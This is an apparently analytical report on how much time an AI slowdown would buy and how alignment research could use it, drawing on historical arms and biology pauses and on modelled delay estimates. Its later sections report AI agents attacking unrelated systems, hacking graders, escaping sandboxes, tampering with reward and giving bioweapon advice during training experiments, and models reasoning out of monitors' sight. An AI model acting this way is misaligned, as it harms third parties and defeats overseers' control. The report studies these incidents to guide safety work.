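| United States, biological weapons ban | No | No | Not scored | Not scored | None | None |
| United States, North Korean freeze, 1994–2002 | Yes, size disputed | No | Poor | Slow | Plutonium only | No plan for a collapse |
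| Iran, talks with Europe, 2003–05 | Yes | Yes | Good at the plants, poor in the economy | Not scored | Not scored | None |
| United States, Iran deal, 2016–19 | Yes, while it held | Yes, while it held | Cut short | Not scored | Strong | Ten years or more, abandoned |
| Ukraine after Minsk, 2015–22 | Disputed | Yes | Good except for ammunition | Rising, with foreign aid | Weak | Terms neither side carried out |
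| Biologists, recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No rival | Yes | Good | Late for risk tests | No rival | A meeting |
| Flu researchers, 2012 | No rival | Disputed | Mixed | Not scored | No rival | 60 days, then open |
| United States, gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | No rival | Disputed | Poor | One large risk study | No rival | A new policy, over two years late |

Five actors made a clear threshold gain, and four of them had a precise task from the start. Biologists had to agree on how to run certain experiments safely, Iran had to finish a conversion plant, the negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted about a year's warning of a bomb, and the American laboratories had to keep known warheads working. Ukraine, the fifth, had a less precise aim. A precise task isn't enough, though, since Britain knew in 1938 exactly how many guns and searchlights it lacked and still didn't make a clear threshold gain.

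Money was not enough either, since the Soviet Union spent heavily and still lost much of its army in 1941. But wherever a government held back money, as with the British army, the American fleet and the Pacific test organization, it later lacked the equipment it needed. Delays helped most when work was already under way, as with Britain's aircraft program and Iran's plant.

All three clear relative gains came from agreements that stopped one side's work and left the other side free to do what mattered to it. When both sides were free to build, neither clearly outbuilt the other overall.

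### Evidence from larger samples

Political scientists and economists have studied far more pauses than these, mostly in wars. *Words of War* (Min, 2025) comes closest to testing whether armies use pauses. According to *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025), Min's data cover more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In 143 of those periods, the talks failed to end the war, and for each of these Min compared the sixty days before the talks with the sixty days after.

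After failed talks, the fighting shifted on average in favor of the side that had been attacked, and results moved closer to what the two sides' material resources would have predicted. Both effects were two to four times as large after the first failed talks of a war as after later ones. When Min placed imaginary talks at random points in the same wars, he found neither effect, so the passage of time alone probably does not explain them.

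Min's explanation is that an attacker starts with more of its strength mobilized, and a lull lets the other side catch up. If so, a delay favors whichever side has more unmobilized strength, which fits the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor. But Min measured battles, not training or weapons production, so he inferred the preparation from its apparent results.

*Military Expenditure in Post-Conflict Societies* (Collier and Hoeffler 2004) reports that governments spend on average 5.2 percent of national income on their armed forces during a civil war, 4.7 percent in the period after one, and 3.3 percent in peaceful countries. Governments emerging from civil war therefore forgo about three quarters of the saving that peace could bring. *What Goes Up Must Come Down* (Armey and McNab 2017), which studied 152 countries from 1988 to 2008, finds that the military's share of the government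 budget falls in the year after a civil war, especially if a treaty ended it. The amount spent on the military does not fall in the short term, so the share evidently falls because other spending recovers first.

This preparation seems to backfire. Collier and Hoeffler found that high military spending in the first ten years after a civil war increases the risk of another one. Rebels can't hold an army together in peacetime, so the government grows stronger relative to them every year, and a large military budget suggests that the government means to break the settlement. That gives the rebels the same reason to fight early as the declining state in Powell's model. Governments that expect another war will also spend more, so spending and war could be correlated without spending causing war. An earlier study by the same economists tried to correct for this statistically and also found that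 spending raised the risk.

Estimates of how often war returns differ mainly because researchers count different things. Collier and Hoeffler put the risk at 44 percent within five years. GSDRC's *What's in a figure* cites one count in which war returned within five years in 13 of 49 countries, or about 26 percent, and a later estimate of 20.6 percent within four years. *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues, 2020) finds that about half of all conflict episodes recurred, but only about 35 percent of pairs of opponents fought each other again. *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* (Quinn and Sharif, 2022) reports that three out of four comprehensive peace agreements kept the peace among signatories, a lower failure rate than many people believe. By most of these counts, a pause was more likely to hold than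 to lead back to war between the same parties.

Researchers disagree about how much an agreement's terms matter. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, finds that peace lasts longer when an agreement changes the parties' incentives, reduces uncertainty about their intentions and provides for accidents. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, reply that such terms will often fail if either side thinks it could do better by fighting. They show that ceasefires are significantly more likely to break down when outsiders pressed for them. Both findings fit North Korea. Inspectors helped keep its plutonium frozen for eight years, but they could not maintain the freeze once the bargain behind it collapsed.

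### Why the cases may mislead

People remember Munich because a catastrophe followed. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, and few people could name ten of them. As an invented example, suppose that 50 out of 100 delays succeed, and that historians write at length about one success in ten and one failure in two. Their readers will see 5 successes and 25 failures, and will put the success rate at 17 percent.

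A delay that prevents a contest leaves little to study. Researchers can only estimate how many bombs North Korea's two unfinished reactors might have fueled, or how many accidents a laboratory avoided by working more slowly.

The table also leaves out delays that a rival refused. *Words of War* recounts that Margaret Thatcher, when asked during the Falklands War why she did not want to negotiate, said Argentina would keep the talks going until Britain found it harder to use force. Ukraine turned down a Russian call for a ceasefire in October 2022 because it expected Russia to use the time to conscript and resupply. The table contains mostly delays that both sides thought they could tolerate, so it can't show what would happen if someone tried to impose a pause on a rival who expected to lose by it.

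Knowing the outcome also affects the scores. If the French had kept a strong reserve behind Sedan in May 1940, Germany might have failed there, and historians might now call the same British rearmament adequate. Leaving disputes open also makes the success rate much less certain. It is 36 percent (5 of 14 actors) if none of the disputed threshold gains was real, and 71 percent (10 of 14) if all of them were. This range does not account for missing cases.

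The fourteen rows are also not independent of each other. Seven are scores for the United States, and four of the delays ended in the same world war, within about two years of each other. A habit of American budgeting, or something peculiar to Hitler, could produce much of what looks like a general pattern.

### The argument from history to AI

People who draw on this history to predict the results of an AI slowdown need an argument along these lines:

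1. Past actors used delays well when they had a precise task, enough money and useful work already under way.
2. AI developers and governments would be in a similar position during a slowdown.
3. A slowdown would therefore have similar results.

Only a few successes support the first premise, and the same conditions were present in some disappointing cases. The second is harder to defend because AI differs from the past cases in several important ways, not all of which favor the same side.

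**With AI, the danger comes from the developer's own product.** German bombers threatened Britain in 1938 whether or not Britain built anything, so a month without preparation was lost. A laboratory that delays its next model also delays whatever harm that model could do, even if its safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime. This favors delay and makes the biologists a closer precedent than the rearming states. The advantage shrinks if a rival builds the model instead, and the argument does not persuade people who doubt the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that many writers see no agreement on AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

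**Rivals can share safety findings.** A laboratory that discovers how to keep a powerful model under control may want its competitors to use the method, since it would also suffer from their accidents. Britain, by contrast, would have gained nothing by giving Germany the plans for the Spitfire. Sharing makes relative gain less important and saves rivals from repeating the same work, so this difference mostly favors an agreed pause. However, Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz summarizes, found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Hatz also describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

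**AI systems can do part of the research.** None of the fourteen actors had comparable help. The supercomputers of stockpile stewardship ran the physicists' models but did not devise new ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a long international halt, suggests that future AI systems could help answer its open questions if people have strong reasons to trust them. A month of delay might then produce far more research than a month did in the past. But finding out which systems deserve that trust is a large part of the research, and a rival who breaks the pause can use equally capable systems to build stronger ones. The past pace of research is therefore a poor guide to what a pause in AI would achieve, and could lead to estimates that are too high or too low.

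**An AI slowdown has no agreed measure of success.** Britain counted squadrons, the negotiators with Iran calculated breakout time, and the weapons laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting its halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. That aim is sensible, but two competent panels could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it had been met. This counts against a slowdown, because a pause with such a vague end condition can drag on, as the 2014 pause did, or stop whenever the people in charge grow impatient.

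**A pause may deprive researchers of what they need to study.** In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, Nora Belrose objects that alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models of that level or weaker. Weapons designers faced a similar limit when they could not test new warheads. Alignment researchers would be better off in that they could run as many experiments as they liked on existing models, while a designer in 1959 could not fully test even an existing warhead. They would be worse off in that they have to anticipate systems that do not exist yet, whereas by 1992 American designers were maintaining mature weapons and had a thousand tests to draw on.

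AI is also harder to monitor than a reactor. Hatz lists the objections that AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. Several works in the review propose that inspectors track advanced chips, much as they track uranium. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it without repeating the training, and nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent.

Together, these differences make the second premise false as a general claim. The cases are weak evidence of how much alignment research a year would produce, but better evidence of how institutions behave during a delay, because that depends less on the technology. Finance ministries cut readiness when a threat looks distant, officials with no deadline finish late, and leaders neglect to ask what the other side is doing. AI laboratories and their regulators could easily make the same mistakes.

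### How other writers have used the comparison

The works in Hatz's review deal with the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They contain less about what people did with a delay. Hatz argues that large differences between nuclear weapons and AI need not make the comparison useless, since it is useful to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is right for someone choosing between institutions, but predicting what a delay would achieve requires the two fields to be much more alike.

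Ord, one of the writers Hatz covers, studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project, so developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system. The scored cases also support starting early, because delays most helped work that had already begun.

The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will object to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The naval treaties suggest that a rival may still accept such an agreement if it gets something it values in return. Japan accepted a smaller fleet for a time in exchange for a ban on new American bases.

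RAND, an American research organization, compares AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the Internet and encryption. The last two comparisons are useful because none of the fourteen delays concerned software.

Asilomar is not as close a model for an AI slowdown as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* suggests. The article compares a proposed AI moratorium with the one on recombinant DNA and presents both as a choice between shaping the technology and letting it shape us. But the biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months, feared no hostile rival, and could settle their question well enough at a four-day meeting. An AI slowdown would have more in common with the gain-of-function pause, when nobody had good figures for the main risk.

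*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that an agreement on AI would need to be stronger than the 2015 Iran deal. But inspection was the strongest part of that deal. The deal failed because the United States left while Iran was keeping to the limits, and more inspectors would not have prevented that.

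## Estimating how much time an AI slowdown would buy

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The project's forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

### Why a pause buys less than its length

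Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Its smaller-scale research continued, and its existing models could still write code and help plan experiments. New chips also keep arriving during such a delay. When training starts, the company can use everything it has learned in the meantime, so the model it starts in January may well be better than the one it would have started in November. AI researchers call such a stock of unused chips and methods an *overhang*.

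Roughly,

delay gained = length of pause × share of progress that stops × share of the lost ground that the laboratory never makes up.

Suppose a six-week pause stops a quarter of a laboratory's progress and the laboratory later makes up half of the loss. The pause then delays the laboratory by 42 × 0.25 × 0.5 days, or about five days. Lifland's two to three days are only 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

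Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy can slow AI development only by reducing an input or making it less productive. The inputs are compute for training, compute for experiments, and the labor of people and AI systems. For example, a ban on models that reason in a form people can't read would probably make the inputs less productive without reducing them.

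### What each tool restricts

Delaying one training run restricts very little, since it leaves experiments and AI assistance untouched. Amodei nevertheless considers six weeks very substantial because, as he says in a passage quoted by *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses to its competitors, while Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives, so a delay that Amodei considers large may barely postpone the danger.

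A *waiting period* lets developers train a model but keeps the finished model out of capabilities research for a set time. It is meant to slow the loop in which each model is used to help build a better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

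Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule might work. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a particular version of the model. For a fixed number of days, the developer could keep training that version but could otherwise use it only for safety testing. Wang would start at 10 days and perhaps increase the period to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear in long tasks or in swarms of AI agents, take longer to find. She considered blocking further training too, but thinks that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and that better methods would accumulate unused until training resumed.

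A *compute cap* limits the share of its chips that a laboratory can use for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts this share from 66 to 20 percent of its compute. The share serving customers then rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. Their estimate of the delay assumes a stricter cap of 15 percent.

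For the example company, a 15 percent cap would cut capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. But the company would keep buying chips, and if its total compute grew 2.8-fold a year, the rate Bodkin (2026) uses for a similar forecast in *AI Takeoff*, its compute for capabilities research would return to the pre-cap level after about 17 months. That would still be far less than it would have had without the cap, but research would be speeding up again. A lasting slowdown would also require compute to grow more slowly. In the theoretical model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete.

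A cap also needs a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but concede that they can't define the category precisely. Some alignment research would therefore fall under the cap, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

A *full halt* stops all work on improving frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could enforce one by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A halt stops experiments and AI assistance with research as well as training, so most of its length should count as delay, though not all. Suppose a laboratory is twelve months from a dangerous model when a one-year halt begins. If it needs only ten months afterwards, because it has more chips and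 its staff have had a year to think, the halt has delayed the model by ten months. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project wants one as soon as possible, as a stopgap while governments negotiate a more durable arrangement.

Some proposals restrict research only if a danger appears. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set a threshold for them. If companies crossed it, policy would push their resources toward safety work or deploying existing AI. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors to judge the risk. Nobody can say in advance how much time such rules would buy, because a company with good evidence of safety would hardly slow down, while one without it might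 have to stop for years.

Nearly all these tools depend on knowing what a laboratory's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could keep to a waiting period on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their use of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors to check it. They think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. All the estimates of delay assume that companies comply.

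### How repeated waits add up

In a hypothetical example of a waiting period, each new model takes 120 days of research at today's pace and doubles the pace of research once researchers can use it. Until the waiting period ends, they keep using the previous model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with no waiting period | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 225 |
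| Finished with a 30-day waiting period | Day 120 | Day 195 | Day 240 | Day 270 |
| Delay | 0 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Take the second model. Without a wait, researchers work at double pace from day 120 and need 60 days. With the wait, they spend 30 days at the old pace, which gets them a quarter of the way, and then need another 45 days at double pace. Each wait costs

length of wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace),

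which here is 30 × (1 − 1/2) = 15 days. The cost repeats with every model, so the delay is longer for later and more powerful systems. It also depends on how much each model improves on the last. If a new model made research only 1.2 times as fast, a 30-day wait would cost just 5 days, because the old model would be nearly as good.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates a more generous figure of 84 days. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, with a fourteen-day wait for each generation, and that nothing advances during the waits. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many.

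### The published estimates

The estimates measure the delay to different end points. A *superhuman AI researcher* is as good at AI research as the best people, so a company could automate that research completely. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually everything, and could do nearly all white-collar work. *Superintelligence* is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gives figures for the first two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to the third. The table also includes two looser end points: dangerous capabilities in general, and an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

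| Measure | Source | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by 6 weeks | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
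| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent compute cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The delay from a waiting period depends on which milestone it is measured to. A 14-day wait delays the superhuman researcher by about 14 days, the top-expert-dominating AI by about 28 and superintelligence by about 37, because more models, and so more waits, come before each later milestone. Gould and Bostock explain that the totals stay small because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

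Longer waits delay superintelligence more, but by less per day of waiting. Raising the wait from 14 to 60 days makes it 4.3 times as long, but the delay only 3.4 times as long. This is probably because waits overlap once models improve quickly, since a laboratory can finish its next model before it is allowed to use the last one.

The waiting period also lengthens the time between the two milestones, which a delay at the start cannot do. A 60 to 90-day wait pushes back the superhuman researcher by about two months and the top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months, so the gap between them grows by 1.5 to 3 months. During that extra time, safety researchers would have very capable systems to study and to help them. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If that is right,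 a month gained between the milestones is worth more than a month gained before the first.

The compute cap buys much more time than the other measures because it restricts experiments every day, not only for a while after each new model. It also takes effect at once, whereas a waiting period does little at first but matters more as AI systems take over the research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap but think that, politics aside, combining the two would be best.

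### Where the figures come from and how far to trust them

The AI Futures Project's model simulates a feedback loop. AI systems write more of the code and get better at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and judging experiments. This speeds up research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. The forecasters do not know how strong these effects are, so they give the model a range of values for each one. They estimate the delay from a policy by comparing when the milestones arrive with and without it. They publish medians, and Lifland stresses that the spread around them is wide.

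The model recently failed an important test. In November METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier had given this a chance of under 4 percent. For their new forecast they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This was sensible, but the model had given those futures a very low probability, and the forecasters could not establish why it had been wrong.

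The repaired model's median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler methods in the same update, most of which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A policy that starts in January 2027 would have only weeks to work before the first milestone if the February date is right, but well over a year if mid-2028 is right.

In Bodkin's variant, changing one assumption moves the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI by 20 months, more than any of the policies in the table does. Bodkin splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a laboratory can check by running the larger experiment. The second is judging whether a better test score means that the model is more useful, which is much harder to check. If AI systems improve equally fast at both, top-expert-dominating AI arrives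 in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. If they improve at the second skill only a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029.

The estimates of delay are still useful. Each one is the difference between two dates from the same model, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. An error in the strength of the feedback does not cancel, because it changes how much each new AI model speeds up research, and therefore how much delay each wait causes. The ranking of the tools is therefore more reliable than the number of days. A six-week training delay would slow progress more than a year-round cap only under a very different model.

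Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90-day period are also generous because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid some waits by releasing many small upgrades to its researchers. To prevent this, Wang's version compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small upgrades eventually add up to an increase in capabilities large enough for the rule to apply.

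### A year or two, or many years

By these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would gain far less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about a third of a year, and the 37 days from Anthropic's current commitment are a tenth. Lifland's upper estimate for a 90-day wait is five months. To gain a year with waiting periods alone, governments would have to make them much longer. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

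The 15 percent cap would reach the lower end of Amodei's range. Adding the five months from a 90-day wait would bring the total to about 17 months. The total may be lower, because a cap that slows new models also reduces the number of waits. A strict cap and a long waiting period together could still plausibly provide the time he asks for, but the six-week training delay could not.

These models do not settle the separate dispute over whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei gives no calculation for his claim, which is conditional on using the time to advance alignment. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them. Larsen and Dean call the year gained from their own cap "most likely insufficient" and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

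The AI Futures Project illustrates what it means by many years in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends to governments. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Ten years is about 29 times the delay that a 60-day wait would produce. Since the project now expects the superhuman researcher in 2027, delaying superintelligence until 2040 would probably take longer than the ten years in the scenario.

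Months of delay are also an incomplete measure of a policy, because a laboratory can do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that moves chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

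These results, like Gan's earlier example, depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, but they still raise a problem for the compute cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cut to 20 percent frees 46 percent of the company's compute. Of that, 32 percentage points go to customers, only 7 to research that does not advance capabilities, and 7 to systems that monitor for misuse. If Gan is even roughly right, the company could make itself considerably safer under the same cap by giving more of the freed chips to its safety researchers.

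## Spending the time on alignment research

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest, for at least six months. Amodei thought a pause made little sense while models were still so weak, and asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" He writes that looking for deception or hacking in such models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

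By 2026, researchers had plenty of AI misbehavior to study. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI startup Hugging Face. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei now thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models about how AI goes wrong. Whether a delay is worthwhile still depends on how much they could learn in the extra months and whether companies would use the time for that research.

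### What an extra month is worth

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should switch from alignment research to delaying dangerous AI. They wanted 40 to 60 percent of the field to work on delay, up from about 20 percent. Thomas Larsen later helped write the proposal for a compute cap.

Their main argument is that a delay gives every researcher more time. In a hypothetical field of 500 people, adding one person for a year adds one researcher-year, while delaying dangerous AI by a week adds almost ten. Some of that time goes to the few best researchers, who may be more than 50 times as valuable as the typical one.

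They also think that time gained just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than time gained earlier, because the field will be larger by then, researchers will know which designs they have to make safe, and AI systems will be able to help. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten ordinary years. If so, six weeks gained at the end would be worth 30 to 60 weeks gained in 2022. But late time has this advantage only if the assistants help alignment research more than capabilities research, and METR estimates that they have already sped up capabilities research at Anthropic a great deal.

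Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a project has four two-month stages, and each depends on the results of the last, it takes eight months no matter how many people work on it. A delay gives a project like this more time to finish.

Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the careful companies may let a careless one build dangerous AI first. Another objection is that people solve hard problems by working on them, not by putting them off. The essay answers that researchers with promising ideas should keep working and that the delay is for their benefit. That is reasonable, but it means the value of a delay depends on how many such researchers there are, and in 2022 the field had few.

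### When to pause

Larsen and colleagues did not say exactly when to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander took up that question in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. None of them would defend a plain six-month pause. Most thought that companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. The overhang might also make AI advance in one jump when the pause ended, and the companies most likely to obey it were the ones that cared most about safety.

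Alexander describes a "surgical" pause that tries to avoid these problems. It would begin just before someone could build dangerous AI, when researchers would have the strongest models to study. It would last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival, so a country two years ahead would pause for just under two years. A leading laboratory could also do this alone.

Perhaps nobody will recognize the right moment to stop or know how long the lead is, so supporters advise caution about both. Caution about when to stop means stopping early, because a laboratory that stops three months too soon studies somewhat weaker models, while one that stops three months too late may already have built the system it feared.

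### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no capable general model to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose thinks much of this work was wrong and some of it still misleads the field. A pause could bring those conditions back.

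Daniel Filan replied that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book of that period, got some things right and described roughly where alignment research later went. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the exchange credits Bostrom with useful theory and a few correct guesses about practice, though most of his guesses now look outdated. That partly supports Belrose, since theorists with nothing to test could not tell which of their guesses were good.

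But the argument applies much less to a pause in 2026. Researchers would still have their current models, which misbehave in ways they had only imagined before. Amodei in effect accepts Belrose's view of the early years but draws the opposite conclusion about the present. The weapons laboratories also learned a great deal after 1992 from designs they already had.

The objection regains some force as a pause gets longer, because later models may differ in ways that matter. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who had spent a pause learning to catch older models misbehaving by reading their written reasoning would now have a less effective method.

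Belrose also took companies' success in making models behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Others answered that a model might only have learned to say nice things to the people who control it. The events of 2026 show that good behavior in tests was weak evidence of alignment, though they don't show that models were hiding their aims. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

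### Making progress and measuring it

Carlsmith names three abilities that keep AI development safe: building more capable AI without disaster (*safety progress*), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a step would be (*risk evaluation*), and holding back when necessary (*capability restraint*). A delay is an act of restraint, and the time it provides has to go into both safety progress and risk evaluation. A laboratory that spent a year improving its training methods without measuring the remaining danger would not know whether it could safely resume.

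Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and puts much of his hope in AI systems that do the research. But he points out that these systems need time too. Someone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but still rejects every form of restraint, has no plan for that case.

At least five kinds of work could fill a delay. The measures in this table are suggestions, and most need someone to write down a target before the delay starts.

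| Work | What it needs most | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Studying current models | Strong models and records of their misbehavior | How much later misbehavior the tests had predicted |
| Interpretability | Full access to a model's internal activity | Share of deliberately planted flaws that the tools find, and false alarms |
| Changes to training | Chips, and people to check the training tasks | Misbehavior on tests that developers did not train for |
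| Security | Engineers, and permission to interrupt other work | How often skilled attackers still get in |
| AI doing alignment research | Chips, automatic scoring and monitors against cheating | Gains on unseen tests that survive further training |

**Studying current models** often means reconstructing an incident. In its work on the hacking exercises, Anthropic reruns a model many times with small changes to the situation to see which changes alter its behavior. It also inspects the model's internal activity. The preliminary finding is that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had contributed to the models' dismissal of the evidence by telling them they had no internet access when they did. The company has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a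 model will break them.

Some of the clearest experiments change how models are trained. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. A task and its grading program are together called an *environment*. If the grading program has a flaw, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

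Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of how much damage flawed training environments do. The company's researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grading program. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that flawed environments can cause serious misalignment, though not that they are its only cause. No one could have run it in 2023, because models at that time could not have carried out such attacks.

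Security is easier to measure than alignment research, which has few goals as precise as one Anthropic set itself in February 2026. The company aimed to build a system that finds ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It named the comparison it would use and set a deadline of January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, after comparing the system with outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters over nearly five months. Anthropic judged its own success, but by a standard it had set beforehand.

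Using AI to do alignment research could change how much work gets done during a delay. Anthropic asked Claude, its AI model, to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Across the ten problems, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

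On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. These averages exaggerate the difference, since the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method beat the best human one by only 20 percent.

In another test, a weaker Claude model worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sixteen such projects could run one after another in six weeks.

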